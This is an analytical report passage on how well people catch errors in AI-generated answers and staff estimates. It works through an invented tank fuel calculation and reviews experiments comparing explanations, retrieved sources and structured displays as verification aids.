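In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check an AI's answers. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had taken from articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read another AI's explanation of the answer.

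| Help with checking | Average time per answer | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | about 41% | about 2% |

The times cover only the answers people judged correctly. The percentages are calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of the answers in each group were wrong.

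People given the explanation took about 20 seconds less per answer than people given the whole article, but they missed roughly one more error in every ten answers. They therefore saved less than four minutes for each additional error they missed. All three groups were equally confident.

Part of this result comes from the instructions. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer. A more neutral explanation would probably have done less harm. Participants who read the explanation also had no article to compare it with, so they had little way to check it.

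*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Both experiments fit Fok and Weld's theory and suggest that an entry such as "60 gallons an hour" should come with the line from the manual rather than a paragraph defending the figure.

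The effect of higher stakes is less certain. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked people to diagnose imaginary creatures made of blocks, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. In the high-stakes group, 28 people thought they could lose a £4.50 bonus by being inaccurate, and read that the disease was life-threatening. In the low-stakes group, 24 people had £1.50 at stake and read that the disease was mild. The high-stakes group took longer over each case, but accepted more of the AI's wrong advice and was no more accurate overall.

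This seems to contradict the bonus result from the mazes. The results probably differ because anyone can check a maze answer by tracing the path, whereas the creatures' symptoms were often hard to judge, so more time didn't lead to an answer. Johnson similarly suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. The study is small, and its two groups differed in both the bonus and the story about the disease. Still, a headquarters should not assume that officers will check well just because lives depend on it.

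People in a headquarters also see how their colleagues work. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a group whose members copy each other. Making checks easier did not by itself reduce the harm from over-reliance, because members still copied colleagues who had not checked. Making checks visible to others did reduce it. The simulation uses no data from real offices, but it gives a reason to have reviewers initial each entry they check.

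### The same estimate three times

In the fuel estimate, which is also invented, the 14 tanks move cross-country for 10 hours and burn 60 gallons an hour each, so they use 14 × 60 × 10 = 8,400 gallons. A 10 per cent reserve brings the total to 9,240 gallons. If a fuel truck carries 2,500 gallons, the company needs four trucks.

The rate itself is realistic. *m1 specs*, a data sheet on the American M1 tank from the website GlobalSecurity, lists 60 gallons an hour for cross-country movement, at least 30 for a "tactical" idle and 10 for a basic idle.

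As prose, the estimate might read, "The company's 14 tanks will move cross-country for ten hours on the first day and will need 9,240 gallons of fuel, including a reserve."

As claims with listed assumptions and planning factors, it has six entries.

| Entry | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The company has 14 tanks in working order. | Claim | Morning status report |
| The tanks will move cross-country for 10 hours. | Assumption | Movement plan |
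| A tank burns 60 gallons an hour cross-country. | Planning factor | Vehicle data sheet |
| The reserve is 10 per cent of the fuel burned. | Planning factor | Unit's standing orders |
| The tanks will burn 8,400 gallons. | Claim | Entries above |
| The company needs 9,240 gallons, including the reserve. | Claim | Entries above |

The spreadsheet has the same inputs, but its program calculates the last two figures.

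| Cell | Label | What the cell contains | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Tanks | `14` | 14 |
| B3 | Gallons per tank per hour, cross-country | `60` | 60 |
| B4 | Hours | `10` | 10 |
| B5 | Reserve | `10%` | 10% |
| B6 | Fuel burned (gallons) | `=B2*B3*B4` | 8,400 |
| B7 | Fuel required (gallons) | `=B6*(1+B5)` | 9,240 |

### Six errors

The next table shows the estimate with one error introduced at a time. The first four errors change the total. Omitting detours or support vehicles leaves it at 9,240, because the original estimate already omits both.

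| Error | Total (gallons) | Prose | Claims with assumptions | Sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip: 8,400 becomes 7,400 | 8,140 | Hidden, because the sentence gives no rate | Exposed if the reader multiplies the listed values | Prevented, because the program multiplies |
| Idling rate of 30 gallons used for cross-country movement | 4,620 | Hidden, because the sentence gives no rate | Exposed to a reader who knows the rate or opens the source | Exposed to the same reader |
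| Rate of 227 litres an hour read as gallons | 34,958 | Exposed only by the size of the total | Exposed by the unit in the source | Exposed by the source, or by an automatic range check |
| Reserve added twice | 10,164 | Hidden, because the sentence gives neither the rate nor the size of the reserve | Exposed if the reader multiplies the listed values | Exposed if the reader opens the formula in B7 |
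| No allowance for detours | 9,240 | Hidden | Hidden, because no entry mentions them | Hidden, because no cell covers them |
| Support vehicles left out | 9,240 | Hidden | Hidden, because every entry is about tanks | Hidden, because every row is about tanks |

The sheet deals best with the arithmetic slip, which does the least harm. A total of 8,140 gallons still needs four trucks, so the company gets enough fuel if the trucks leave full. Using the idling rate is much more dangerous because it cuts the order to two trucks, and 4,620 gallons last the tanks five and a half hours.

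Both structured forms show the idling rate of 30 gallons an hour, but a reader could easily accept it because it is a real rate for the same tank. *Bulk Petroleum Computation Methods*, an Army training text, explains that a tracked vehicle burns fuel at a different rate in each operating mode. The entry should therefore include the source's operating mode along with the number, just as the water rate entry included the climate.

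An experienced officer might catch the litres error in any form, since 34,958 gallons would fill 14 fuel trucks, one for each tank. The structured forms help the officer trace it to the rate. The doubled reserve is harder to notice and adds one unnecessary truck. The sheet could make it slightly harder to find than the list does, because a reader who trusts the program's arithmetic may not think to multiply the visible values.

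The list and the sheet have an advantage over prose partly because the sentence left out some numbers. If it had included the 60 gallons and the 10 per cent, a careful reader could have found all four errors. A list or a sheet mainly makes such an omission easier to notice, because a missing rate leaves a gap.

A reviewer would find no such gap in the list for detours. The 10 hours come from a movement plan that assumes the tanks can take the direct route. If a blocked road adds two hours, the tanks need 14 × 60 × 12 = 10,080 gallons, and the 9,240 they have, including the reserve, run out an hour before they arrive. A reviewer could still confirm every entry in the list, because the status report does show 14 tanks and the movement plan does give 10 hours.

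The estimate omits the support vehicles for a similar reason. Suppose the company's recovery vehicle, ambulance and ammunition trucks together burn 90 gallons an hour. They need 990 gallons with the reserve. That raises the total to 10,230 gallons, so the company needs a fifth fuel truck. The error would be much larger for an armoured division, which has far more other vehicles in proportion to its tanks. StrategyPage's *Armor* (2001) reports that American armoured divisions burned 565,000 gallons a day in the 1991 Gulf War, and that M1 tanks used only 40 per cent of it.

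If a reviewer checks only what is on the page, the detection rate d for a missing item is zero, so p × d × L is also zero, however little effort the checks take.

Finding such omissions takes a list from another source, as it did with the claim lists. *Part A Historical Data Method*, an Army fuel worksheet, has separate lines for idling, cross-country movement and secondary roads for each kind of vehicle. If a staff lists every vehicle in the company on such a form, an empty row for the ammunition trucks will be obvious. The form would show that the detour was missing only if somebody had thought to add a row for it. It also makes checking more work again, since eight kinds of vehicle with three rates each make 24 rates to look up, most of which hardly affect the total.

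## Experiments: do structured formats help people find errors?

The fuel example shows which errors a careful reader could find in each format, but not how many errors people actually find. Two experiments measured this by giving people machine-written solutions with planted mistakes. In one, students found more mistakes when the display let them follow each number from step to step. In the other, people did at least as well with plain prose as with more elaborate formats. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers changed different things in each experiment.

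### Four displays of the same solution

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students from two American universities check solutions to school arithmetic problems. One problem was to find the area of a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Each student checked ten solutions and named the step with the mistake in any they judged wrong.

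Each student saw one of four displays. The first was a plain chain of thought, the model's reasoning written in ordinary prose. The second showed the same reasoning one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth. The third turned each step into a line of a simple program and listed the current value of every variable. The fourth was a graph that showed quantities as boxes and the operations connecting them as arrows. The last three displays were interactive, and they also put the problem next to the solution, summarised its numbers, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

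| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like display | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students did significantly better at both tasks with each interactive display than with plain prose. The differences in accuracy among the three interactive displays could easily be chance, and so could the difference in time between any two of the four formats. On average, students with the graph traced 7.7 of nine mistakes to the right step, compared with 5.9 for those with plain prose.

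It is hard to know which feature helped. The three interactive displays shared the side-by-side layout, the summary and the colours, and these may explain most of the improvement. If so, a staff could get much of the benefit without drawing any graphs, by putting the personnel report and the order next to the estimate and marking each figure in the same colour in the estimate and in its source.

Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked them all wrong without reading them would have scored 90 per cent, more than the average accuracy for any display. Localisation, which means naming the step that contains the error, is better evidence than accuracy. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a blind guess would find the faulty one 14 to 25 per cent of the time.

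The paper also has some errors in its statistics. It reports the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, localisation and time, but three different measurements are unlikely to match to two decimal places. The result is also implausible for time, because the averages differ by at most seven seconds and the times had a standard deviation of about 40. The Mann–Whitney U statistic counts pairs of people and adds a half for each tie, so it must end in .0 or .5, but one printed value is 300.8. These may only be mistakes in writing up the results, and the percentages may well be right. Still, somebody should rerun the tests on the raw data before a headquarters spends money based on the results.

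### Six ways of writing a solution

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve each problem in six styles and showed the results as static text. The problems covered school arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions. Fifty people, recruited in classes at the researchers' university, looked for errors.

Two of the structured styles resemble formats a staff might use. In plan-and-solve, the model writes a plan and carries it out. In least-to-most, it divides the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. The other styles were a direct answer, a chain of thought, a majority vote over several chains of thought, and a solution based on a template from similar problems.

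| Style | False alarms on correct solutions | Faulty step identified, if the reader picked a step | Faulty step identified, all wrong solutions | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 58% | 3 |
| Chain of thought | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 88% | 11 |
| Several chains with a vote | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65% | 0 |
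| Plan-and-solve | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50% | 13 |
| Smaller questions | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73% | 11 |
| Template | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44% | 7 |

(The other five participants saw no difference between the styles. The fourth column is calculated from the paper's counts, and includes people who noticed nothing or could not decide on a step.)

The false-alarm figures are weak evidence. Plain chain of thought had two false alarms and plan-and-solve had five, a difference of three answers. If the styles were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up about four times in ten. For the smaller questions, the chance is about one in four. Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, although that answer expresses doubt rather than a claim to have found a mistake.

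The gap in localisation between chain of thought and plan-and-solve is harder to dismiss, because the probability of such a gap arising by chance is about 0.4 per cent in a rough test that treats the answers as independent. The comparison is also fair in one important respect, since the researchers planted errors for both styles in the same tasks, arithmetic and logic puzzles. They planted errors in factual questions only for the smaller-questions and template styles, so the results for those two styles partly reflect a different kind of problem.

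Plan-and-solve may do badly because its solution repeats material from its plan. If a wrong number appears in both, a reader might reasonably mark either one, but only one counts as the planted error. In a headquarters this wouldn't matter, because an officer who marks a wrong fuel rate in the calculation helps as much as one who marks it in the list of planning factors. But some readers probably were confused. None of the 12 who found the right step in a plan-and-solve solution also named the type of mistake correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for chain of thought.

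### How the two results fit together

Plain chain of thought is the only format that both experiments tested. Zhou and colleagues found displays that outperformed it, but the other experiment included none of them, so the two experiments' results don't directly contradict each other.

The experiments also differed in what they varied. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same set of steps in four ways. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each style, and acknowledge that the solutions may therefore have differed in length, wording and detail as well as in structure. A plan adds text to read, whereas the colours and the graph make the existing text easier to follow. People may benefit when a display makes a number easy to trace, but not when the model writes more about its approach. This explanation fits both experiments, though neither tested it.

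Lim and colleagues' set-up also left little room for a structured style to improve on plain prose. Each participant saw the same problem in all six styles, so anyone who worked out the answer once could check the other five versions against it. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and people noticed that something was wrong in 92 to 96 per cent of the faulty ones, whatever the style. With plain chain of thought, people identified 66 per cent of faulty steps in one experiment and 88 per cent in the other. That gap is larger than the one between plain prose and the graph, so the set-up may matter more than the format.

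A third experiment suggests that graphs are not always the best format. In an exploratory round, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tried a flowchart of the steps a web-browsing system had taken. People caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with an early version of the panel of requirements and assumptions discussed above. Each design had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from how hard the questions were.

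The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process looked reasonable. The graph in the arithmetic experiment showed every number and operation, so the mistake was visible. The flowchart showed actions, such as visiting a website, but the mistake was often in how the system carried one out. For the fuel estimate, a graph in which 14 tanks, 60 gallons and 10 hours lead to 8,400 gallons would help a reader notice a wrong operation, but a flowchart box labelled "look up consumption rate" would look the same whether the rate was right or wrong.

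The code-like display is the closest of these formats to a spreadsheet. Its results are encouraging, even though a language model wrote its values, so it could show a wrong sum.

### When errors are rare

Most of a staff estimate is usually right, but between half and nine tenths of the solutions in these experiments were wrong. In the test of editable assumptions by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, every first answer was wrong. Experimenters plant so many errors because it lets them use fewer participants. For example, an experiment needs about 150 wrong entries per format to have a good chance of showing that a format raises the detection rate from 66 to 80 per cent. That takes 17 people per format if each sees nine errors. If each officer instead reviews a realistic estimate with two errors, it takes about 75 officers per format, and few headquarters could spare that many.

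But the frequency of errors changes what a detection rate is worth. Let p be the share of entries that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct entries that a reviewer marks as wrong. The proportion of the reviewer's objections that are justified is then

p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Taken at face value, Lim and colleagues' figures show that readers detected about 92 per cent of errors both with chain of thought and with the smaller questions, but their false-alarm rate was 7.7 per cent with chain of thought and 20.8 per cent with the smaller questions.

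| Wrong entries in 100 | Style | Errors caught | False alarms | Objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Chain of thought | 82.5 | 0.8 | 99% |
| 90 | Smaller questions | 83.1 | 2.1 | 98% |
| 5 | Chain of thought | 4.6 | 7.3 | 39% |
| 5 | Smaller questions | 4.6 | 19.8 | 19% |

The two styles are equally good when nearly everything is wrong, but when five entries in a hundred are wrong, the smaller questions produce about 12 more false alarms without catching any more errors. If each false alarm takes 10 minutes to look into, staff spend two extra hours on them, and officers who keep finding nothing may stop objecting. Zhou and colleagues were unlikely to detect such a difference, because each student saw only one correct solution, so correct solutions were viewed only about 31 times per display.

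People may also look less carefully when errors are rare, which would lower d. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI that wrote the code. The code was right in two tasks, had a fault that made an automatic test fail in two, and had a fault that the tests missed in two. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults, although the researchers had told them that the tests covered only the basics.

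Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This finding is fragile because the 11 cases came from only six people. If the pattern is real, a single good result was enough for people to relax, and an officer reading an ordinary estimate would see dozens of good results in a row. Overall, hidden faults were no easier to catch after a failed test than before it (40 against 39 per cent).

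People fixed 28 per cent of the hidden faults in the first half of the experiment and 51 per cent in the second half, after they had seen how their first three solutions had turned out. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Even so, a staff could easily try giving its reviewers similar feedback by planting an occasional mistake in a routine estimate, telling the reviewer afterwards whether they caught it, and removing it before the estimate goes any further. This would also measure how often reviewers catch mistakes in the staff's own documents.

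### The formats people prefer

A headquarters that tries several formats will probably ask its officers which one they like. When Lim and colleagues asked, plan-and-solve came first with 13 votes, although readers located errors poorly with it. Chain of thought and the smaller questions got 11 votes each, so the margin was too narrow to show that people prefer what works worst. When asked which style made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 people chose chain of thought and only six chose plan-and-solve, which suggests that many of them knew what had helped.

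When asked which style made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 participants chose plan-and-solve, 15 chose the smaller questions and only four chose chain of thought. The worrying implication is that a style can make people feel surer of their judgement without helping them judge the reasoning any better.

In other studies, preference and performance matched better. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the graph got the highest ratings for finding faulty steps, and the students who used it found the most. Each student saw only one display, however, so the ratings are not direct comparisons. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants also preferred the most effective of the three new designs, the early version of the panel. But when the researchers asked some of them which design would best help them check an answer, the system's full record ranked first on average,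 although it was the least liked overall. Preferences also varied widely, and every design was one participant's favourite and another's last choice.

Preference and confidence are therefore poor substitutes for counting errors. When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The sixteen people who caught one hidden fault and missed another rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, on average, for the one they caught. Comparing ratings between people was less informative, because some people rate themselves highly whatever they do. An officer who signs off an estimate could record how thoroughly they checked it, and a rating well below that officer's usual one would be a reason to check the estimate again.

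### Mistakes nobody planted

Lim and colleagues checked by hand that each faulty solution contained only one planted error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, and all the reviewers had trouble with errors of omission. The paper warns that planted errors may differ from natural ones in kind and in how often each kind occurs.

Natural errors of different kinds also occur together. According to *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), experts who reviewed AI-drafted documents for drug regulators found no critical regulatory errors, but plenty of smaller ones. These included an effect's onset given as 11 hours when the data showed 7, a claimed relationship between dose and effect where none existed, and missing dosing schedules and control-group results. A staff estimate can easily combine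 a miscopied figure, an unsupported conclusion and a gap, and experiments that plant one error per solution can't show how well people handle such a mixture.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used real runs of their web-browsing system, so the mistakes were ones it had made by itself. In one task, people asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of twelve attempts, it could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. This is almost the same error as the 4-gallon water rate, where a plausible number also replaced one the system didn't have. In a later test of the finished panel, participants often checked the parts they could be certain about, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere. Someone reviewing a spreadsheet could do the same, even though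 the arithmetic doesn't need checking because the spreadsheet computes it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness with natural errors. People answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI had got 76 of them wrong. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but made no meaningful difference on the questions it had got wrong. People's average accuracy would therefore improve more if the AI were right more often, even if they got no better at catching its mistakes.

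The most realistic evidence comes from *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which describes three X-ray experiments that a person ran with several AI agents. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by the agents below the lead agent. These are not detection rates in the usual sense, because the agents caught many errors themselves, possibly before the person had a chance to. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person often caught results that made no scientific sense, particularly by looking at plots. For an estimate, that would mean having software check the formulas where possible and giving the officer a map or chart on which an impossible rate of advance stands out.

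### School problems and staff estimates

Someone could turn the fuel estimate into a school problem: "A company has 14 tanks, and each burns 60 gallons of fuel an hour. How much fuel does it need for 10 hours, with a 10 per cent reserve?" The rate cannot be wrong here, because the problem supplies it. A solution might use 30 instead of 60, but a student could catch that by rereading the question. An officer checking an estimate that uses the idling rate has no question to compare it with.

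Zhou and colleagues planted nine types of error, including wrong calculations, wrong units, wrong operations and missing steps. Their experiment could have included the slip from 8,400 to 7,400 gallons, the litres read as gallons and the doubled reserve, but not the missing detours and support vehicles, because a school problem defines what the solver has to count. The summary of the problem's numbers may have been one of the most helpful features, but it also depends on the problem being complete and correct. If a model summarised the inputs for a staff, the summary could contain the same wrong rate as the estimate.

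The researchers recognise that their problems were far below their participants' level. They argue that checking a solution is a different skill from producing one, much as a programmer can review someone else's code, and they expect their design principles to carry over to spreadsheets and medical diagnosis. That is plausible for the part of checking that involves following steps. But their students could also redo a whole problem in about a minute, which is seldom possible with an estimate. Professionals may have to go back to the raw evidence. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) points out that checking an AI's analysis of tissue can require looking at the original images.

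These experiments therefore apply best to the calculations in an estimate, where the inputs are known and the question is whether somebody combined them correctly. A graph or a code-like display might well help an officer spot a wrong formula, such as one that adds the reserve twice, even if the officer already has a spreadsheet. The experiments offer little guidance on the choice of rate, the list of vehicles or the state of the road, because the students never had to question the information in the problem.

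## Checking against evidence from outside the model

An officer who doubts a fuel rate needs something to compare it with, such as a manual or last week's fuel records. A tidier version of the same estimate doesn't supply this. Experiments mostly support the idea that a new format helps when it gives the checker evidence the model did not write, although a new format can also help without it. They also show that many people never open the sources in front of them.

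### Measuring whether a justification helps

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure how well a model's justifications let a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Raters, who can be people or other models, judge answers without the justification and with it. The answers fall into four cells, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the judgement without the justification was correct. The researchers work out how often the judgements made with the justification are correct in each cell, then average the four results:

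balanced verifiability = (a + b + c + d) ÷ 4

The table shows the four cells for two models that answered school arithmetic problems. Three small commercial models acted as raters.

| Cell | The model's answer | Judgement without the justification | Llama 3.1 8B (78% of answers right) | DeepSeek-V3 (96% of answers right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Wrong | Incorrect | 0.595 | 0.073 |
| b | Wrong | Correct | 0.764 | 0.263 |
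| c | Right | Incorrect | 0.893 | 0.950 |
| d | Right | Correct | 0.963 | 0.991 |
| Average | | | 0.804 | 0.569 |

The cells have equal weight because plain accuracy can give a high score to a reader who accepts every answer. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, so is that reader. On the balanced measure, the same reader scores 1 in both cells with right answers and 0 in both cells with wrong ones, which averages to 0.5, the same as guessing.

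DeepSeek-V3 comes close to that. After reading its justifications, the raters usually accepted its wrong answers, including about three-quarters of those they had rejected without the justifications.

Among the seven models compared, those that answered more questions correctly tended to score lower. Exceptions included Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90 per cent of a set of competition problems right and had the highest score on them, 0.833. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences makes the text around wrong answers more convincing. But strong models also tend to make their few mistakes on hard problems, where any justification is difficult to judge. The raters also wrote out some reasoning before judging an answer alone, but not before judging one with its justification, so they may have accepted more wrong answers in the second case partly because they had reasoned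 less.

The researchers chose this arrangement because it agreed best with human judgements. Those judgements came from 19 students, who assessed solutions to competition problems, half of which were wrong. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the justification. Their accuracy was 0.836 with the answer alone and 0.809 with the justification, which works out at 127 and 123 correct judgements out of 152. The study suggests that justifications add little for people who can work out the answer themselves. It doesn't show that justifications do harm, because a difference of four judgements could easily be chance.

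The small models gained much more. When they had to judge an answer without writing out any reasoning, their accuracy rose from 0.550 with the answer alone to 0.848 with the justification. An officer who doesn't know a tank's fuel consumption is in a similar position, because the justification contains information the officer lacks. But the officer can't work out whether the stated fuel consumption is right, as he or she could with a step in a calculation.

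### Restyling the justification

Zhu and colleagues also had a small model rewrite the justifications of three open models without changing the answers. One version used numbered steps with a single claim or calculation in each, much like the splitting described earlier. Another used formal, precise language, and a third removed repetition. On school arithmetic, every style lowered every model's score, by 0.015 to 0.080. On the other questions, the changes were mostly small and went in both directions.

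Wording the less certain answers more cautiously hardly helped either. Hedging all the answers or none usually worked best, because the models often failed to detect their own errors.

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students found more mistakes with interactive displays than with plain prose, which seems to contradict the results above. But those students had the original problem beside the solution, so the display made it easier to compare the two. The raters in the restyling test were also language models, which cannot benefit from colours or layout. A better format can therefore help when the page contains something reliable to compare with. In an estimate, it might help readers check the headcount if the personnel report is alongside, but not a fuel rate with no source.

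### Two methods that raised the score

For mathematics, the researchers had a model compare each answer with several other solutions to the same problem, note where they differed, and rewrite the justification to point out the doubtful steps. For example, if the answer to a fuel problem added the reserve twice and the other solutions added it once, the rewritten justification would flag the extra addition.

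For factual questions, a model extracted the claims from the justification, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The justification was then rewritten with a visible note after every doubtful claim.

| Method | Questions | Scores before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative solutions | School arithmetic | 0.736 to 0.773 | 0.027 to 0.083 |
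| Alternative solutions | Competition mathematics | 0.734 to 0.778 | 0.024 to 0.061 |
| Outside fact-check | Academic subjects | 0.625 to 0.657 | 0.045 to 0.086 |
| Outside fact-check | Questions that tempt models into confident errors | 0.636 to 0.685 | 0.026 to 0.069 |

Each range covers three models, and the score rose in all 12 cases. The biggest improvements were often in catching wrong answers that the raters would otherwise have accepted. For one model's arithmetic, the raters caught 61 per cent of these, up from 42 per cent.

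Alternative solutions did not reliably help with factual questions and lowered one score by 0.069. Zhu and colleagues suggest that comparing calculations can reveal an inconsistency, but that someone still has to verify each factual claim. Similarly, comparing drafts of the water estimate could expose a multiplication error but not a wrong rate that all the drafts share.

The size of the gains is uncertain. Unaltered arithmetic answers from one model, Tulu 3.1, score 0.757 in this comparison, but 0.788 and 0.839 elsewhere in the paper. That spread is about as large as the biggest gain, so the consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than the size of any one of them. The raters were also all models, and nobody has tested whether the rewritten justifications help people.

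The only outside check in this test was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received the question, the claim and the full response, but no manual or other document. The test therefore measured the value of a second opinion from a stronger model, which may not be available to staff who already use the best model they can get. Experiments with people give better evidence about whether documents help.

### Passages compared with explanations

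Irons and colleagues ran an experiment with articles about threatened animals. People given a model's explanation were the fastest, but they recognised only about half as many wrong answers as people given three retrieved paragraphs.

Accepting too many answers made little difference to overall accuracy, because most of the answers were right. People with the whole article judged 85.7 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 83.1 per cent for those with the paragraphs and 80.8 per cent for those with the explanation. These differences were not statistically significant.

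The kind of help people received also affected how much they trusted the AI that had written the answers. People given the explanation rated their trust in that AI at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people given the article and 4.3 for people given the paragraphs. But they trusted the explanation itself no more than the others trusted the article or the paragraphs, so a staff that asks officers whether they trust the explanations could miss this effect.

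The form of help mattered little for simple answers, such as where a study took place. For answers that combined information from several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs, though that difference could be chance. People with the paragraphs rejected more of these longer answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm them. An officer may therefore need only a single passage to check a fuel rate, but probably needs the whole report to check a conclusion about the enemy's intentions.

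The experiment may overstate how much the paragraphs would help in a headquarters, for two reasons. Some of the wrong answers were far from the truth, such as Alberta for a study that took place in Scotland, so the right paragraph made the error obvious. Irons and colleagues also left out articles for which participants had mostly not opened the supporting information. The results therefore apply to people who look at the evidence, which many people don't do.

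### Fact-checkers with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help on a harder task. They asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, the company's model, were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its work, and everyone could also search the web.

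The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right about only 60 per cent of them, so agreeing with it was a poor strategy.

| What people saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Search results alone made no clear difference, so the benefit seems to have come from selecting the relevant lines. When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, they were right 84 to 86 per cent of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when the assistant was wrong. Showing people one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it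 wasn't neither helped nor harmed them, possibly because there was so much to read.

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also compared retrieved passages with explanations, and according to Jain and colleagues, passages avoided over-reliance there too. The agreement matters because the new result is fairly weak by itself. The gain was four percentage points (p = 0.023), and the researchers tried nine kinds of help. If none of them worked, the chance that at least one would produce a result this extreme is roughly one in five.

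The figures for people without help are also inconsistent. If the assistant was right on 60 per cent of the sentences, accuracies of 71.3 per cent on those sentences and 61.5 per cent on the rest should average about 67.4 per cent, not 69.3. The gain could therefore be about two percentage points larger or smaller than it seems.

The researchers later repeated the test with people from the same pool, who had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7 per cent, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the assistant's full work with its verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy. Officers who check estimates every day may resemble these practised checkers. If so, putting a passage beside each planning factor may mainly save them the time of looking for it.

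### Sources that people don't open

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions with the help of an AI that was right half the time. The sources the AI cited were links to real web pages, mostly accurate and relevant. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
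|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When the AI was wrong, people did best with sources alone, and adding an explanation removed most of the benefit. Even with sources alone, they gave the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. One reason is that 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't click. People who clicked also took about twice as long. Because people chose whether to click, some of the difference in accuracy may come from more careful people clicking more often.

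People can also catch some errors without outside evidence, by noticing that an explanation contradicts itself. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, the AI said yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share roughly half. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation like this, people were right 30.3 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent when the explanation was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, and something else about those questions might explain the difference. Staff can use software to find and highlight figures in an estimate that contradict each other.

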